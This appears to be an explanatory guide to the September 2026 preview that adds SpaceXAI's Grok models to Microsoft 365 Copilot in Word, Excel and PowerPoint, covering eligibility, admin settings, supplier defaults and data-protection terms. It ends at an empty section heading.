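# Grok in Microsoft 365 Copilot: access, model choice and professional tone after September 2026

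## What Microsoft added to Copilot in September 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Microsoft's workplace apps. On 12 September 2026, Microsoft began a preview that lets some customers use Grok, a family of AI models from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, as the model behind Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Customers must be in the Frontier program, Microsoft's early-access scheme, and an administrator must first switch Grok on. The preview excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and the countries of the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland).

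Microsoft announced all this in a post on its Tech Community site, *Expanding model choice in Copilot with Grok*. Most public knowledge of the preview comes from that post, often through summaries by journalists and consultants. *Microsoft Adds Grok to Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (Quintet, 2026), published the same day, is one of the fuller summaries. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, shared the news on X with the words "Welcome Grok!" Musk replied there that Grok was now available in Copilot. He added that his spreadsheets and presentations would be "10 times better" with it, according to Mullick (2026) in *Elon Musk welcomes Grok integration into Microsoft Copilot*. Mullick reports no measurement behind the figure, and Musk was talking about his own company's product.

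Punto Informatico reports in *Grok arriva in Word, Excel e PowerPoint, ma l'Europa resta fuori* that Microsoft has not disclosed which version of Grok it uses, and guesses that it is Grok 4.6, a model from August. The guess is reasonable because the next version, Grok 4.7, came out only in October, according to buckleyPLANET's *Grok Bot versus Claude* (2026). Musk had postponed it the day before the announcement, Quintet reports. But Microsoft was already offering an older and cheaper version, Grok 4.1 Fast, in other products, so it may be using an older model in Copilot too.

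### How the model, the product and the customer fit together

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. With further training to follow instructions, it can draft a letter, answer a question about a contract or propose a spreadsheet formula. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok are families of such models, and the versions within a family differ in ability, speed and price.

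Copilot takes the user's typed request, collects relevant text from the open document or the organisation's files, sends both to a model and returns the result. Microsoft can therefore change the model without changing the rest of the assistant, as it did in the September preview.

The model also receives a system prompt, a set of instructions from the product's operator that users usually don't see. The operator can use it to set the tone of the answers, rule out certain subjects or describe the available tools, so the same model can come across quite differently in two products. That is why Windows Central's *Grok is officially inside Microsoft Word and Excel* told readers not to expect the irreverence of Grok's X replies in their spreadsheets.

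A tenant is one organisation's Microsoft 365 environment, including its users, data and settings. The administrators who run it decide which features its users get, so two companies with the same version of Word can have different choices of model in it.

Microsoft's Frontier program lets enrolled customers try Copilot features before general release, while the features can still change. When Microsoft opened parts of the program to individual subscribers in September 2025, it explained that apps label these features "Frontier" and that users can rate them with a thumbs up or down for the product teams.

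For the preview, Microsoft added SpaceXAI to its public list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customer data on its behalf under contract. Microsoft's own privacy and security commitments therefore cover the use of Grok in Copilot. Such arrangements long predate the current wave of AI, and Windows Central notes that Microsoft relies on subprocessors even to power its data centres.

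The company behind Grok was called xAI until 2026, then SpaceXAI, and by October 2026 it also called itself SpaceXSI. Microsoft's announcement uses SpaceXAI, but some news reports from the same week still use xAI, including The News International's *Microsoft adds grok models to Copilot across Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (2026). Microsoft's documentation contains both names. The name on a page doesn't reliably show how recent the page is, because Microsoft uses SpaceXAI in at least one article about an older product.

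### How outside models came into Copilot

OpenAI's models powered Copilot from the start. On 24 September 2025 Microsoft added Anthropic as a second supplier and said in the same announcement that OpenAI's latest models would continue to power the assistant (Microsoft, 2025). At first, users could choose Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 in only two places, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm that follows the company. One was Researcher, a Copilot agent that compiles reports. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in several steps with some independence.) The other was Copilot Studio, which organisations use to build their own agents.

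According to Topedia's *Reminder* (2026), Microsoft then took on Anthropic as a subprocessor and began enabling Anthropic's models in commercial tenants from 7 January 2026. The setting was on by default for most of these tenants, but not for those in the EU, the EFTA countries or the UK. Microsoft now also offers Claude for editing in Excel and uses Anthropic's models in Copilot Cowork, which carries out tasks across Outlook, Teams and other apps.

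OpenAI, Copilot's oldest supplier, became a subprocessor in July 2026. Microsoft had been running OpenAI's models on its own Azure cloud service. The new arrangement covers models that OpenAI operates, beginning with GPT-5.6, according to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor*. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 the preferred model for Copilot that same month, Quartz (2026) reported. When Microsoft added Grok, OpenAI's model was still the preferred one, and Claude had been an established alternative for most of a year.

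Grok had already reached Microsoft's customers through the company's cloud services. On 19 May 2025, at its Build conference for software developers, Microsoft said that it would host Grok in its cloud. Axios' *Microsoft will host Elon Musk's Grok in its cloud* (2025) reports that the company put its catalogue at 1,900 models. The service, Azure AI Foundry (now Microsoft Foundry), is for developers, who rent a model and build it into their own software. Microsoft added Grok 4.1 Fast to Copilot Studio on 19 February 2026. Up to that point, an office worker might have used Grok through something a developer had made, but could not have picked it in Copilot while writing a document.

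### Other Grok products for Microsoft users

Several other products combine the names Grok, Copilot and Office, and they are easy to confuse. The closest in appearance is SpaceXAI's own add-in, an extra program that runs inside an Office app and opens a sidebar where the user talks to Grok directly. SpaceXAI announced the PowerPoint version on 16 June 2026 and has also released Word and Excel versions. In Word, according to SpaceXAI, the agent can search the web, rewrite paragraphs and build whole documents. According to Roboin's *xAI brings Grok to PowerPoint* (2026), the PowerPoint version makes slides from an outline, draws charts, generates images and searches X, and it can use recent emails or files on SharePoint and Google Drive as material.

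The add-in is free to install from Microsoft's Marketplace but requires a paid Grok plan. The preview requires a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence instead. Both use SpaceXAI's model, but SpaceXAI makes the add-in and Microsoft makes the product in the preview. Features therefore do not automatically carry over from one to the other. For example, a buckleyPLANET comparison prompted by the Copilot preview lists live access to X among Grok's main attractions, but the news reports of Microsoft's announcement do not mention it as something Grok can do inside Copilot. A marketing team that wants Grok for searching X should first check whether the preview supports it.

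Grok in Copilot Studio causes a different confusion, because the product there is Microsoft's, but its release didn't put Grok into Word. In February, Microsoft offered a text-only model to people who build agents, limited to customers in the United States and off until an administrator opted in for the whole tenant, according to its *xAI Grok 4.1 Fast now available in Copilot Studio* (2026). Microsoft's *More choice, more flexibility* presented the model to those builders as an option for "fast reasoning and flexible agent design".

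The preview's contract terms also differ from the earlier ones for SpaceXAI models in Copilot Studio. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds SpaceXAI Grok models for Word, Excel, PowerPoint*, Microsoft employee Shintaku (2026) warns readers about a Microsoft help article called "Connect to SpaceXAI models". The article predates the preview by more than six months and covers Copilot Studio, where SpaceXAI did not act as a subprocessor. Shintaku sums up its message as "use at your own risk". Microsoft's overview of AI models uses a separate term, "independent processor", for an AI company that handles data under its own terms and outside Microsoft's safeguards. Readers who find the older article first could easily assume, wrongly, that the same terms apply to the preview.

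GitHub Copilot is easier to distinguish from Microsoft 365 Copilot because the two share little beyond the name. It is an assistant for programmers from GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing software code. buckleyPLANET lists it, along with Foundry and Copilot Studio, among the places where Grok is available. If a company's programmers already use Grok in GitHub Copilot, that does not turn it on in Word.

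Developers using Foundry pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. buckleyPLANET reports a list price for Grok 4.1 Fast of $0.20 per million tokens sent to the model and $0.50 per million it produces. Those prices do not directly apply to the preview, which requires an organisation to have Copilot licences.

### Microsoft's reasons and the conditions for going further

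Microsoft says it added Grok mainly to give customers a choice of models. "Our multi-model strategy gives customers access to leading AI models," the company wrote in its announcement, as quoted by Windows Central. It also promised that the Copilot experience would stay the same. According to The News International, Microsoft is starting with a preview because it wants feedback on how customers use Grok in everyday work.

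Both reasons would apply equally to any capable model from any company, and others have offered their own explanations. Windows Central suggests that an extra supplier protects Copilot against outages at the others, and says Grok is strong in mathematics and multi-step logic, but it attributes neither point to Microsoft. buckleyPLANET points to low prices and to Grok 4.6's rank of roughly third, at its launch, on the leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When Claude arrived in 2025, Directions on Microsoft noted that some reports said Microsoft wanted to depend less on OpenAI, while others said Claude had done better than GPT in Microsoft's own tests. The wish to depend less on OpenAI could plausibly extend to Grok, but Claude's test results can't explain Grok's addition.

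Microsoft says it will consider customer feedback, usage and what Quintet calls "overall product fit" before extending Grok to more of Copilot. The preview's most obvious omission is Copilot Chat, the general-purpose chat window. None of the reports gives a date for the expansion or a required level of use.

The sources also differ on how firm the plan is. According to Quintet, Microsoft is deciding whether to bring Grok to more parts of Copilot. Shintaku writes of an "intent" to make it more widely available as the company studies how customers use it, and Windows Central expects general support at some point. Quintet's version is safer to plan by, because if Microsoft is still weighing the evidence, it has not committed to a wider release. In *Grok Models coming to M365 Copilot*, Quickenden (2026) tells British and EU readers that they will have to wait a little longer, but he quotes Microsoft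 as ruling Grok out there "during the preview", without promising that it will arrive afterwards.

The nearest precedent is Claude, which went from an option in Researcher and Copilot Studio to a default setting in most commercial tenants in fifteen weeks. Grok started in a more prominent place, in three of the most widely used Office apps, but was off by default. On 13 November, nine weeks into the preview, buckleyPLANET still described Grok as something a user "in the right tenant" would find in the menu.

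Quintet reports that Microsoft also says it tests every model, validates its safety and reviews it under the company's Responsible AI rules before customers can use it. The press accounts don't include Grok's results from those checks, so customers have to take Microsoft's word that Grok passed or try it on their own work.

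## Who can use Grok, and how an administrator turns it on

A user gets Grok in Word, Excel or PowerPoint only if five things are true. They are best checked in this order, because changing a setting won't help someone who has no licence or whose organisation is in Europe.

1. The user has a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence.
2. The user or the organisation has enrolled in the Frontier program.
3. The organisation is outside the EU, the EFTA countries and the UK.
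4. An administrator has turned on SpaceXAI's models for that user.
5. Microsoft's rollout has reached the user.

In a blog post of 14 September, Shintaku lists the licence, the enrolment and the administrator's setting as conditions for using Grok. Quickenden quotes Microsoft on the excluded countries and adds that the rollout is phased, so a customer who qualifies may still have to wait.

### Licences and Frontier enrolment

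An organisation buys Microsoft 365 Copilot licences on top of its ordinary Microsoft 365 subscription and assigns them to particular users. A company with 1,000 Word users and 50 Copilot licences can give Grok to at most 50 people.

People with a Microsoft 365 Personal, Family or Premium subscription can also join Frontier, so they might expect to get Grok. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Frontier*, they turn Frontier on separately in the Copilot settings of Word, Excel and PowerPoint on the web. Some Frontier features have reached home subscribers this way. In September 2025, Microsoft gave Personal and Family subscribers Agent Mode, which lets Copilot work through a longer editing task in Word or Excel.

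The evidence suggests, however, that Grok is for organisations only, so a home subscription probably doesn't include Grok in Word. Shintaku states the licence requirement without any exception for consumers, and Quintet describes the preview as being for "some business users". Shintaku also places Grok under the Product Terms and the Data Protection Addendum, which are contracts with organisations, while consumer Frontier features come under the Microsoft Services Agreement, Microsoft's contract with individuals. Grok is also off by default, and a home subscription has no administrator to turn it on.

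The product names are easy to confuse. Microsoft's *MC1296489*, a notice about Claude in Word, calls the work product "Microsoft 365 Copilot (Premium)", while "Microsoft 365 Premium" is one of the home subscriptions.

According to Shintaku, either the user or the organisation can enrol in Frontier at work. An earlier guide to the program notes that an organisation's settings may determine who can use its features (Shintaku, 2026), so an employee may need the administrator's agreement to enrol. Copilot at Work's *Microsoft Frontier* describes three ways for an administrator to give access, depending on whether the feature is an agent or part of an Office app. Microsoft changed one of the three while the article was being written. Grok in Word looks much more like part of an app, so an employee who already uses a Frontier agent may still lack Frontier access in Word.

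Administrators who limit Frontier to certain people also have to update the list by hand. Microsoft stopped letting them assign Frontier to groups from 13 November 2025 and turned existing group assignments into lists of individual users (*MC1181201*, 2025). They can still grant access to an AI supplier such as SpaceXAI by group. Unless Microsoft has since reversed the Frontier change, a new employee who joins a finance group with SpaceXAI access will get that access automatically, but won't see Grok until someone adds them to Frontier too.

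### Countries, governments and schools

Quickenden quotes Microsoft as saying that Grok "will not be available to Frontier customers" in the EU, the EFTA countries or the UK during the preview. In a company with staff in several countries, who can use Grok depends on whether "customers" means the company or the employee.

It most likely means the company. Microsoft sets the regional defaults for Anthropic's models by where the organisation is, and its instructions to administrators begin "If your organization is in a region". Microsoft has used different wording when access depends on where a person is. Its *MC1388706* (2026) describes an earlier preview of Copilot for Legal, a tool for reviewing contracts in Word, as open to "users located in the United States only". On this reading, an American company's employee in Munich can have Grok, but a German company's employee in New York can't.

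This is an inference from the wording, and Microsoft may apply a stricter test. Quickenden suggests that organisations with "tenants in multi region" may see the SpaceXAI setting even if they operate in Europe, but doesn't explain how Microsoft would treat their European staff. A cautious company can leave those staff out of the group that gets Grok until Microsoft confirms the rule, especially since European data rules may also affect the decision.

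Administrators in Europe cannot turn on Grok in the preview, although they could turn on Anthropic's Claude models, which Microsoft left off by default there.

A Canadian or Australian organisation should qualify for the Office preview, because the exclusion that Quickenden quotes covers only European countries. It may have to wait longer, since Quickenden expected the rollout to begin in the US. Microsoft also says on its general Frontier help page that early features start in English for subscribers based in the US. Some Microsoft pages seem to limit Grok to the United States, and the company's notices to administrators still said "xAI (US only)" in March 2026, but that label applies to the older service for building agents in Copilot Studio.

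US government bodies that use one of Microsoft's separate government clouds (GCC, GCC High and DoD) should assume for now that they don't have Grok. Microsoft doesn't offer Anthropic's models there, or show customers a switch for them, because the models lack certification under FedRAMP, the US government's security approval scheme for cloud services. Those customers can't use OpenAI's own servers either. It would be surprising if Microsoft had let SpaceXAI in first, during a preview, but neither Shintaku nor Quickenden says whether it has.

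They don't mention schools and universities either. Microsoft normally serves education customers from its commercial cloud, so the obstacle that keeps Claude out of government clouds wouldn't apply to them. An education tenant with Copilot licences and Frontier access may well qualify, but its administrator should look for the SpaceXAI entry before promising Grok to staff.

### Turning on SpaceXAI in the admin center

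The Microsoft 365 admin center is the website where administrators manage a tenant. According to Shintaku, Microsoft controls Grok there with the same type of switch as Claude. The clearest walkthrough covers OpenAI's entry on the same page and comes from Jain (2026), in *OpenAI as a Copilot Subprocessor*. With SpaceXAI in OpenAI's place, the steps are these:

1. Sign in to the admin center as an AI Administrator or a Global Administrator.
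2. Open Copilot, then Settings, then "View all".
3. Select "AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors".
4. Under "Available subprocessors for your organization", select SpaceXAI.
5. Choose all users, specific users or groups, or no users, and save.

Jain was writing in August, a month before SpaceXAI joined the list, so it is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that the last two steps apply to Grok. Microsoft announced in *MC1263276* (2026) that administrators could assign a supplier to chosen users, and said the control would cover "all current and future third-party model providers". buckleyPLANET also described Grok in November as "a line item in the Microsoft 365 admin center". The entry might appear under the company's old name, xAI, since Microsoft uses both names.

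Microsoft's instructions disagree on which role an administrator needs and how to reach the page, and either discrepancy could delay an administrator. Microsoft asks for a Global Administrator, who can change almost anything in the tenant, in its article on Anthropic as a subprocessor. It asks for an AI Administrator, a narrower role, in its instructions for Claude in the Office apps. Jain accepts either. It makes sense to try the narrower role first. In the subprocessor article, administrators go through "Data access" to turn the models on and "User access" to turn them off. In the Office instructions, they use "View all", as Jain does, which avoids having to guess the right heading.

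Until April 2026, an administrator could only turn an outside supplier on or off for the whole tenant. Now the administrator can turn one on for up to 999 users and groups in any combination. The groups come from Entra ID, Microsoft's directory of an organisation's accounts, and can contain other groups. This makes a large pilot easy to set up, but it can also give people access by accident. If the "Finance" group contains "Finance Berlin", turning on SpaceXAI for Finance includes the Berlin staff.

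An administrator can allow or block SpaceXAI as a supplier, but can't approve one version of Grok and hold back the next. An organisation that has to test each model version before staff use it can't enforce that rule with this setting. It would have to block SpaceXAI altogether or repeat its tests whenever Microsoft changes the version.

Microsoft says it also enforces the assignments outside Office, in Copilot Studio and in the admin center for Power Platform, its tools for building business apps. It warns that limiting a model to certain groups may affect existing agents. A company that already runs Grok agents from Copilot Studio should find out who uses them before it restricts SpaceXAI to a small Office pilot. An earlier opt-in for Copilot Studio does not cover Word, where Grok needs SpaceXAI turned on as a subprocessor.

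Jain recommends recording the reason for the choice and the number of the Microsoft notice it responds to, so that auditors can later follow the decision. Microsoft suggests telling the helpdesk, which is good advice with a pilot group because the first calls will probably come from colleagues asking why they don't have Grok.

### Defaults for SpaceXAI, Anthropic and OpenAI

Grok is off by default, so a tenant won't have it unless an administrator turns it on. Models from the other two outside suppliers are on by default in many tenants.

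Anthropic's models have been on in most commercial tenants since January 2026. For EU, EFTA and UK tenants, Microsoft introduced a separate setting for Claude in the Office apps, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*. The setting was on by default from 4 May, at first for Excel and PowerPoint. When Claude became available for editing in Word later that month, Microsoft said it would be off by default in the same countries. A European user could therefore have had Claude in Excel but not in Word without the administrator changing any settings.

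According to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026), Microsoft plans to turn Anthropic's models on by default in Europe too from 9 December 2026, unless an administrator has disabled the setting. It plans to move the models' processing inside its European data boundary at the same time.

The OpenAI models that Microsoft runs on Azure stay available whatever the administrator chooses for OpenAI's setting. Microsoft's two customer notices about the new setting don't match. In *MC1422074* (2026), Microsoft said the setting would be off from 9 July and would switch on automatically on 24 July unless an administrator had selected "No users". In MC1421915, it described the setting as staying off until an administrator opts in.

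According to Jain, the notices differ because Microsoft sent them to different customers. Ordinary commercial tenants got the automatic switch, while the opt-in version went to groups such as high-compliance organisations, sovereign regions and customers with custom licences. The inclusion of sovereign regions looks doubtful, because Jain also reports that OpenAI-operated models aren't available in sovereign clouds. But Directions on Microsoft (2026) confirms that the automatic switch happened, with OpenAI-operated models on for eligible commercial customers as of 24 July. An administrator who isn't sure which notice applied can check the setting.

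| Supplier | Usual default in commercial tenants | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Off | Not available in the EU, EFTA countries or UK during the preview |
| Anthropic | On | Off in the EU, EFTA countries and UK until 9 December 2026, apart from the separate Office setting |
| OpenAI, on its own servers | On since 24 July 2026 | Off in some tenants until an administrator opts in |

Grok's "off by default" setting may not be permanent. Microsoft turned OpenAI's setting on after only 15 days, and Anthropic's European default is about to change after most of a year. Microsoft has announced nothing similar for Grok, and such a change is less likely for a preview feature. Still, an organisation that has decided against Grok should select "No users" and save it, if the page allows, because doing so stopped the automatic switch for OpenAI. It should also keep reading Microsoft's notices.

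### Three users in one company

Suppose an American food company with a tenant in the United States has joined Frontier, and its administrator has turned on SpaceXAI for a group called Finance Pilot.

Dana is an analyst in Ohio. She has a Copilot licence, the administrator has put her on the Frontier list, and she belongs to Finance Pilot. She meets every condition that she or her company controls, so Grok should appear in her model menu in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. If it doesn't appear in the first few days, Microsoft's rollout probably hasn't reached her yet.

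Jonas does the same job in Hamburg, with the same licence and group membership, in the same American tenant. Microsoft's wording suggests that it goes by the organisation's location, in which case he gets Grok too. If it goes by his own location, he doesn't, and his administrator can't change that. The company can check whether Grok appears in his menu, but it should first decide whether it wants him to have it. If Jonas worked for a German subsidiary with its own German tenant, that tenant would be excluded for the whole preview.

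Dana's colleague Lee is also in Finance Pilot but has no Copilot licence. Lee doesn't get Grok, because group membership only gives permission to use a supplier. This may puzzle Lee, since Microsoft also offers a more limited Copilot Chat in some Office apps, so an unlicensed user can have a Copilot button without the product the preview requires. A Microsoft 365 Premium subscription on Lee's personal account wouldn't help. The company would have to assign Lee a Copilot licence and then check that Lee is on the Frontier list.

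### When Grok doesn't appear

If Grok is unavailable to a user, it doesn't appear in their menu, whatever the cause. Checking which other options appear is enough to tell most of the causes apart.

- The user may be in the wrong place, such as the general Copilot Chat window, which the preview doesn't cover.
- The user may have signed in with a personal account. The account name in the corner of the Office window settles this.
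- The user may have no Copilot licence. An administrator can see this in the user's entry in the admin center. If Claude appears in the Word menu, the licence is probably fine.
- The user may not have Frontier access. If the app shows no "Frontier" labels on any feature, enrolment is the first suspect. An administrator should look for the user's own name on the Frontier list and not rely on a group.
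- The tenant may be in an excluded country or a government cloud. In that case the page of AI suppliers probably has no SpaceXAI entry, as happens with Anthropic in government clouds. A commercial tenant in the US with no entry is more likely to be waiting for the rollout or to lack Frontier access.
- The administrator may not have turned SpaceXAI on for this user. If nobody in the organisation has Grok, the setting may still be at "No users". If some colleagues have it, the user may be missing from the chosen group.
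- The rollout may not have arrived. This is the best explanation when two colleagues have the same licence, Frontier access and group membership, but only one of them has Grok.

The last case can arise because Microsoft releases Copilot features to some users within a tenant before the rest, according to its Copilot release notes (Microsoft, 2026). The wait can be long. When Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor, the new setting began to appear in December 2025, and Microsoft expected it to reach all organisations only by the end of February 2026.

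Microsoft requires both a Copilot licence and Frontier enrolment for the Copilot for Legal preview, which it opened to Frontier users worldwide. A user who has that preview but not Grok has therefore almost certainly met the first two conditions for Grok. This test isn't perfect, because administrators can give access to agents and to app features in different ways.

Some users will think they have the preview when they have installed SpaceXAI's own add-in. If Grok has its own sidebar and prompts for a Grok account, it is the add-in, and the administrator's choice about SpaceXAI as a Copilot subprocessor doesn't apply to it.

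### Access since September

Access to the preview appears not to have changed between September and early December 2026. In mid-November buckleyPLANET still described the rollout as starting with Frontier customers. The headline items in ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026) include Claude's new default and new controls over bots in Teams, but not Grok.

Microsoft's release notes list only features that have reached general availability, so they are a poor place to look for small changes to the preview. If Grok appears there, it has left the preview in at least one app. A notice in the Message Center, the part of the admin center where Microsoft tells administrators about coming changes, would be an earlier sign. Microsoft used such notices for Copilot for Legal. It first limited that preview to users in the United States, announced in June that it would open it to Frontier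 users worldwide, and revised the timetable in October. It then said it would announce general availability in a separate notice. An administrator waiting for Grok in Europe, or in Copilot Chat, can watch for a similar notice and check whether it widens the preview or ends it. Only ending the preview would remove the need for Frontier.

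## What happens to documents and prompts sent to Grok

When a user picks Grok, Copilot sends the request and any text gathered for it to a model made by SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI handles that text as Microsoft's subprocessor, so the customer's existing contract with Microsoft covers it. Neither Shintaku nor the press has reported where SpaceXAI processes the text or how long the company keeps it.

### The route of one request

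Suppose Dana, the analyst in Ohio, opens a supplier's contract in Word, picks Grok and types "summarise this contract". The last column below shows whether the public information about each step concerns SpaceXAI itself, subprocessors in general or Copilot in general.

| Step | What happens | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Dana picks Grok and types her request | SpaceXAI |
| Gathering | Copilot takes text from the contract and may add other work material that Dana can open | Copilot in general |
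| Sending | Copilot adds its system prompt and sends everything to the model | Subprocessors in general |
| Processing | Grok writes the summary | SpaceXAI's role as subprocessor; location undisclosed in the announcement's coverage |
| Return | Copilot shows the summary in Word | Copilot in general |
| Microsoft's record | Microsoft 365 logs the exchange for Dana's company | Copilot in general |
| SpaceXAI's record | SpaceXAI may or may not keep a copy | Undisclosed in the announcement's coverage |

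Copilot can gather only material that the user already has permission to open, but for many office workers that is a lot. According to Microsoft's description, reproduced by its partner WWT, the Researcher agent works across a user's emails, chats, meetings and files. Summarising one contract in Word requires far less material. But if Dana asks whether the contract matches what the supplier offered in spring, Copilot may fetch her emails from that time, and passages from them would then go to Grok too. Shintaku and Windows Central mention no narrower limit for Grok than for other models. An organisation should therefore assume that whatever Copilot can fetch for a user can reach SpaceXAI.

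Under Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms*, the company's general privacy statement applies when Copilot searches the web to answer a request, whichever model the user picks. The Data Protection Addendum, Microsoft's contract with customers about their data, doesn't cover any use of Bing within a product. *Copilot Admin Toggles*, judeper's guide for financial firms, says web search in Copilot is on by default and advises turning it off.

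Grok in Copilot most likely runs on servers that SpaceXAI operates. Microsoft says of models it hosts itself, "Data does not leave Microsoft." Topedia's *OpenAI as a subprocessor for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio* (2026) explains that when OpenAI is a subprocessor, processing happens on OpenAI's infrastructure. Microsoft hosts Grok for developers in its own cloud and could in principle do the same for Copilot, but then it would have had little reason to add SpaceXAI to its subprocessor list.

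That list is the best place to look for the location. An edition from before SpaceXAI joined lists each technology supplier's task and the places where it processes data (Microsoft, 2025). Some entries name a few countries, while the entry for Akamai, which speeds up the delivery of web content, lists only "Worldwide". An administrator can look up SpaceXAI in the current edition on Microsoft's Service Trust Portal.

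Copilot's auditing runs through Purview, Microsoft's set of compliance tools, according to an IntuitionLabs guide for life-science companies. If the log shows only "Copilot" and doesn't name the model, it can't be used to tell a client which of the client's documents went to SpaceXAI. The administrator can check whether it names the model by making the same request with Grok and with GPT, then comparing the two entries.

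### What SpaceXAI must do as a subprocessor

Microsoft requires its subprocessors to use customers' data only for the services it hired them to provide. Before becoming a subprocessor, a company must pass an assessment under Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance, Microsoft's programme of minimum security and privacy requirements, and accept contractual commitments that let Microsoft keep its own promises to customers. Microsoft says it continues to check that subprocessors meet the requirements. Microsoft describes these rules for AI subprocessors as a group, so they should bind SpaceXAI, but its contract with SpaceXAI isn't public.

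For customers, Shintaku lists the Product Terms, the Data Protection Addendum and enterprise data protection, which is Microsoft's set of privacy and security commitments for business users of Copilot. If these terms conflict, the Data Protection Addendum prevails. Its definition of customer data includes all text and files that a customer provides through the service, which would cover both Dana's request and the contract she wants summarised.

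The addendum bars Microsoft from using customer data for advertising, market research or profiling users, whichever subprocessors it employs, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). Microsoft must also report a security incident within 72 hours and try to redirect police requests for data to the customer. If SpaceXAI mishandled the contract, Dana's company would therefore raise the matter with Microsoft, with which it has an agreement, rather than with SpaceXAI.

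The limit on purpose can still allow work that no user asked for. On the same page as the rules for AI subprocessors, Microsoft says it may use such companies to help build product features and to troubleshoot. Both can count as services that Microsoft has engaged a supplier to perform. Microsoft doesn't say there which suppliers do this work, so a customer that wants SpaceXAI to see its data only when someone picks Grok would need to ask whether SpaceXAI is one of them.

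Microsoft must also notify customers before adding a new AI subprocessor. Since May 2026 the notice period has been 30 days, down from six months. In exchange, customers can disable the supplier "until at least 6 months after notice". The words "at least" make six months a minimum, although PPC Land takes the clause to mean that the option expires then. Microsoft has already exceeded that minimum with Anthropic, which became a subprocessor in January 2026 and whose models administrators can still turn off in December. If Microsoft's notice about SpaceXAI dates from the announcement on 12 September, customers have a contractual right to block Grok until about 12 March 2027. After that, Microsoft can decide whether to keep the option.

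Customers may not receive the notice automatically. In the 2025 edition of the list, Microsoft promised automatic notices to Microsoft 365 administrators in the European Economic Area and the UK, and told everyone else to sign up for them. Almost all customers who can use Grok are outside those regions.

### Training, retention, human review and copyright

The general rule for subprocessors almost certainly bars SpaceXAI from training its models on documents that arrive through Copilot, because training a model for its own use isn't a service to Microsoft's customers. Shintaku's summary of the Grok terms doesn't mention training. A year earlier, Shintaku (2025) described Microsoft's broader commitment not to use a tenant's data or prompts to train public AI models, but he was writing about OpenAI's models on Microsoft's own cloud.

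When Microsoft does want to train on customers' data, it has put the permission in its terms. Under those terms, customers of Dragon Copilot, a separate product for clinicians, instruct Microsoft and its subprocessors to use their data for training, including through human review. A customer who disagrees has to stop using the product. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), which covers the past year's changes to the Product Terms up to 15 November, lists no comparable clause for Grok, and none of its entries mention Grok or SpaceXAI.

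Retention is less clear, because a company that processes text only for an agreed purpose may still store it. According to Jain, OpenAI offers zero data retention, with limitations, for the interface that Microsoft uses in some Copilot features. IntuitionLabs reports that retention guarantees for Anthropic's models differ between two arrangements. Microsoft may have a similar agreement with SpaceXAI, but neither example shows that it does. SpaceXAI may still hold a copy of the text after an organisation deletes its own Copilot history.

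Coverage of the preview also leaves open whether SpaceXAI's staff can read prompts, for instance when an automatic filter flags one as possible misuse. This risk is small for most office work, but it could be reason enough for a law firm with privileged documents, or a company preparing an unannounced merger, to rule out Grok until Microsoft gives a written answer.

Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment probably covers Grok. Under the commitment, Microsoft defends business customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI products, on certain conditions. The commitment covers Anthropic's models in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where Anthropic has the same status as SpaceXAI. But Shintaku doesn't list it among the terms that cover Grok, so a marketing team that plans to publish Grok's output should get confirmation first.

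### How the Copilot Studio terms differed

When Microsoft offered Grok 4.1 Fast to agent builders in February 2026, it made no such commitments of its own. SpaceXAI hosted the model outside Microsoft's systems, and customers used it under SpaceXAI's enterprise terms and data protection addendum. Microsoft said agent builders had to review and accept those terms before using the model, and told them not to use it in production.

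Microsoft once had a similar arrangement for Anthropic. Microsoft has said that its commitments on where data stays, its audit and compliance requirements, its service guarantees and its copyright cover did not apply under that arrangement. It replaced the arrangement when Anthropic became a subprocessor.

In February, Microsoft said that customer data sent to Grok in Copilot Studio "is not retained or used to train xAI's models". Customers are now likely to ask about retention and training in Word too, but that assurance can't be assumed to apply there because it covered a different service under a different contract. Although Microsoft was more explicit about training under the earlier, weaker arrangement, customers are in a stronger position overall in Word because Microsoft itself is now responsible for what its supplier does.

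An organisation may have both arrangements at once. Microsoft's terms apply when Dana summarises a contract with Grok in Word, but SpaceXAI's may apply when a colleague sends the same contract to a Grok agent built in Copilot Studio, unless Microsoft has since brought that service under the subprocessor arrangement. A company that writes a single rule for using Grok at work should check both sets of terms.

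### The EU Data Boundary and Europe's exclusion

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's commitment to store and process business customers' data within the EU and EFTA countries, with published exceptions. It is an obvious possible reason Microsoft left Europe out of the preview, but Microsoft doesn't say so in the sentence Quickenden quotes. Neither he nor Windows Central reports another reason.

The boundary doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Anthropic's Claude models were outside it when Anthropic became a subprocessor, but European administrators could still turn them on. Microsoft could have done the same with Grok. It also excluded the UK, which isn't part of the boundary.

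Microsoft may not have finished its preparations. When it limited Grok in Copilot Studio to the United States in February, it said it was still evaluating its readiness for other regions. Unfinished preparations would also fit a preview, but this explanation is a guess.

Microsoft promises some customers elsewhere that it will process their Copilot requests within their own country, a commitment known as in-country processing. It excluded Anthropic's models when it introduced Anthropic as a subprocessor, and OpenAI-operated models are still excluded, according to Topedia. A Canadian or Australian organisation that chose Copilot for this commitment should expect Grok to be excluded too, until Microsoft confirms otherwise.

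### Whether to allow the data path

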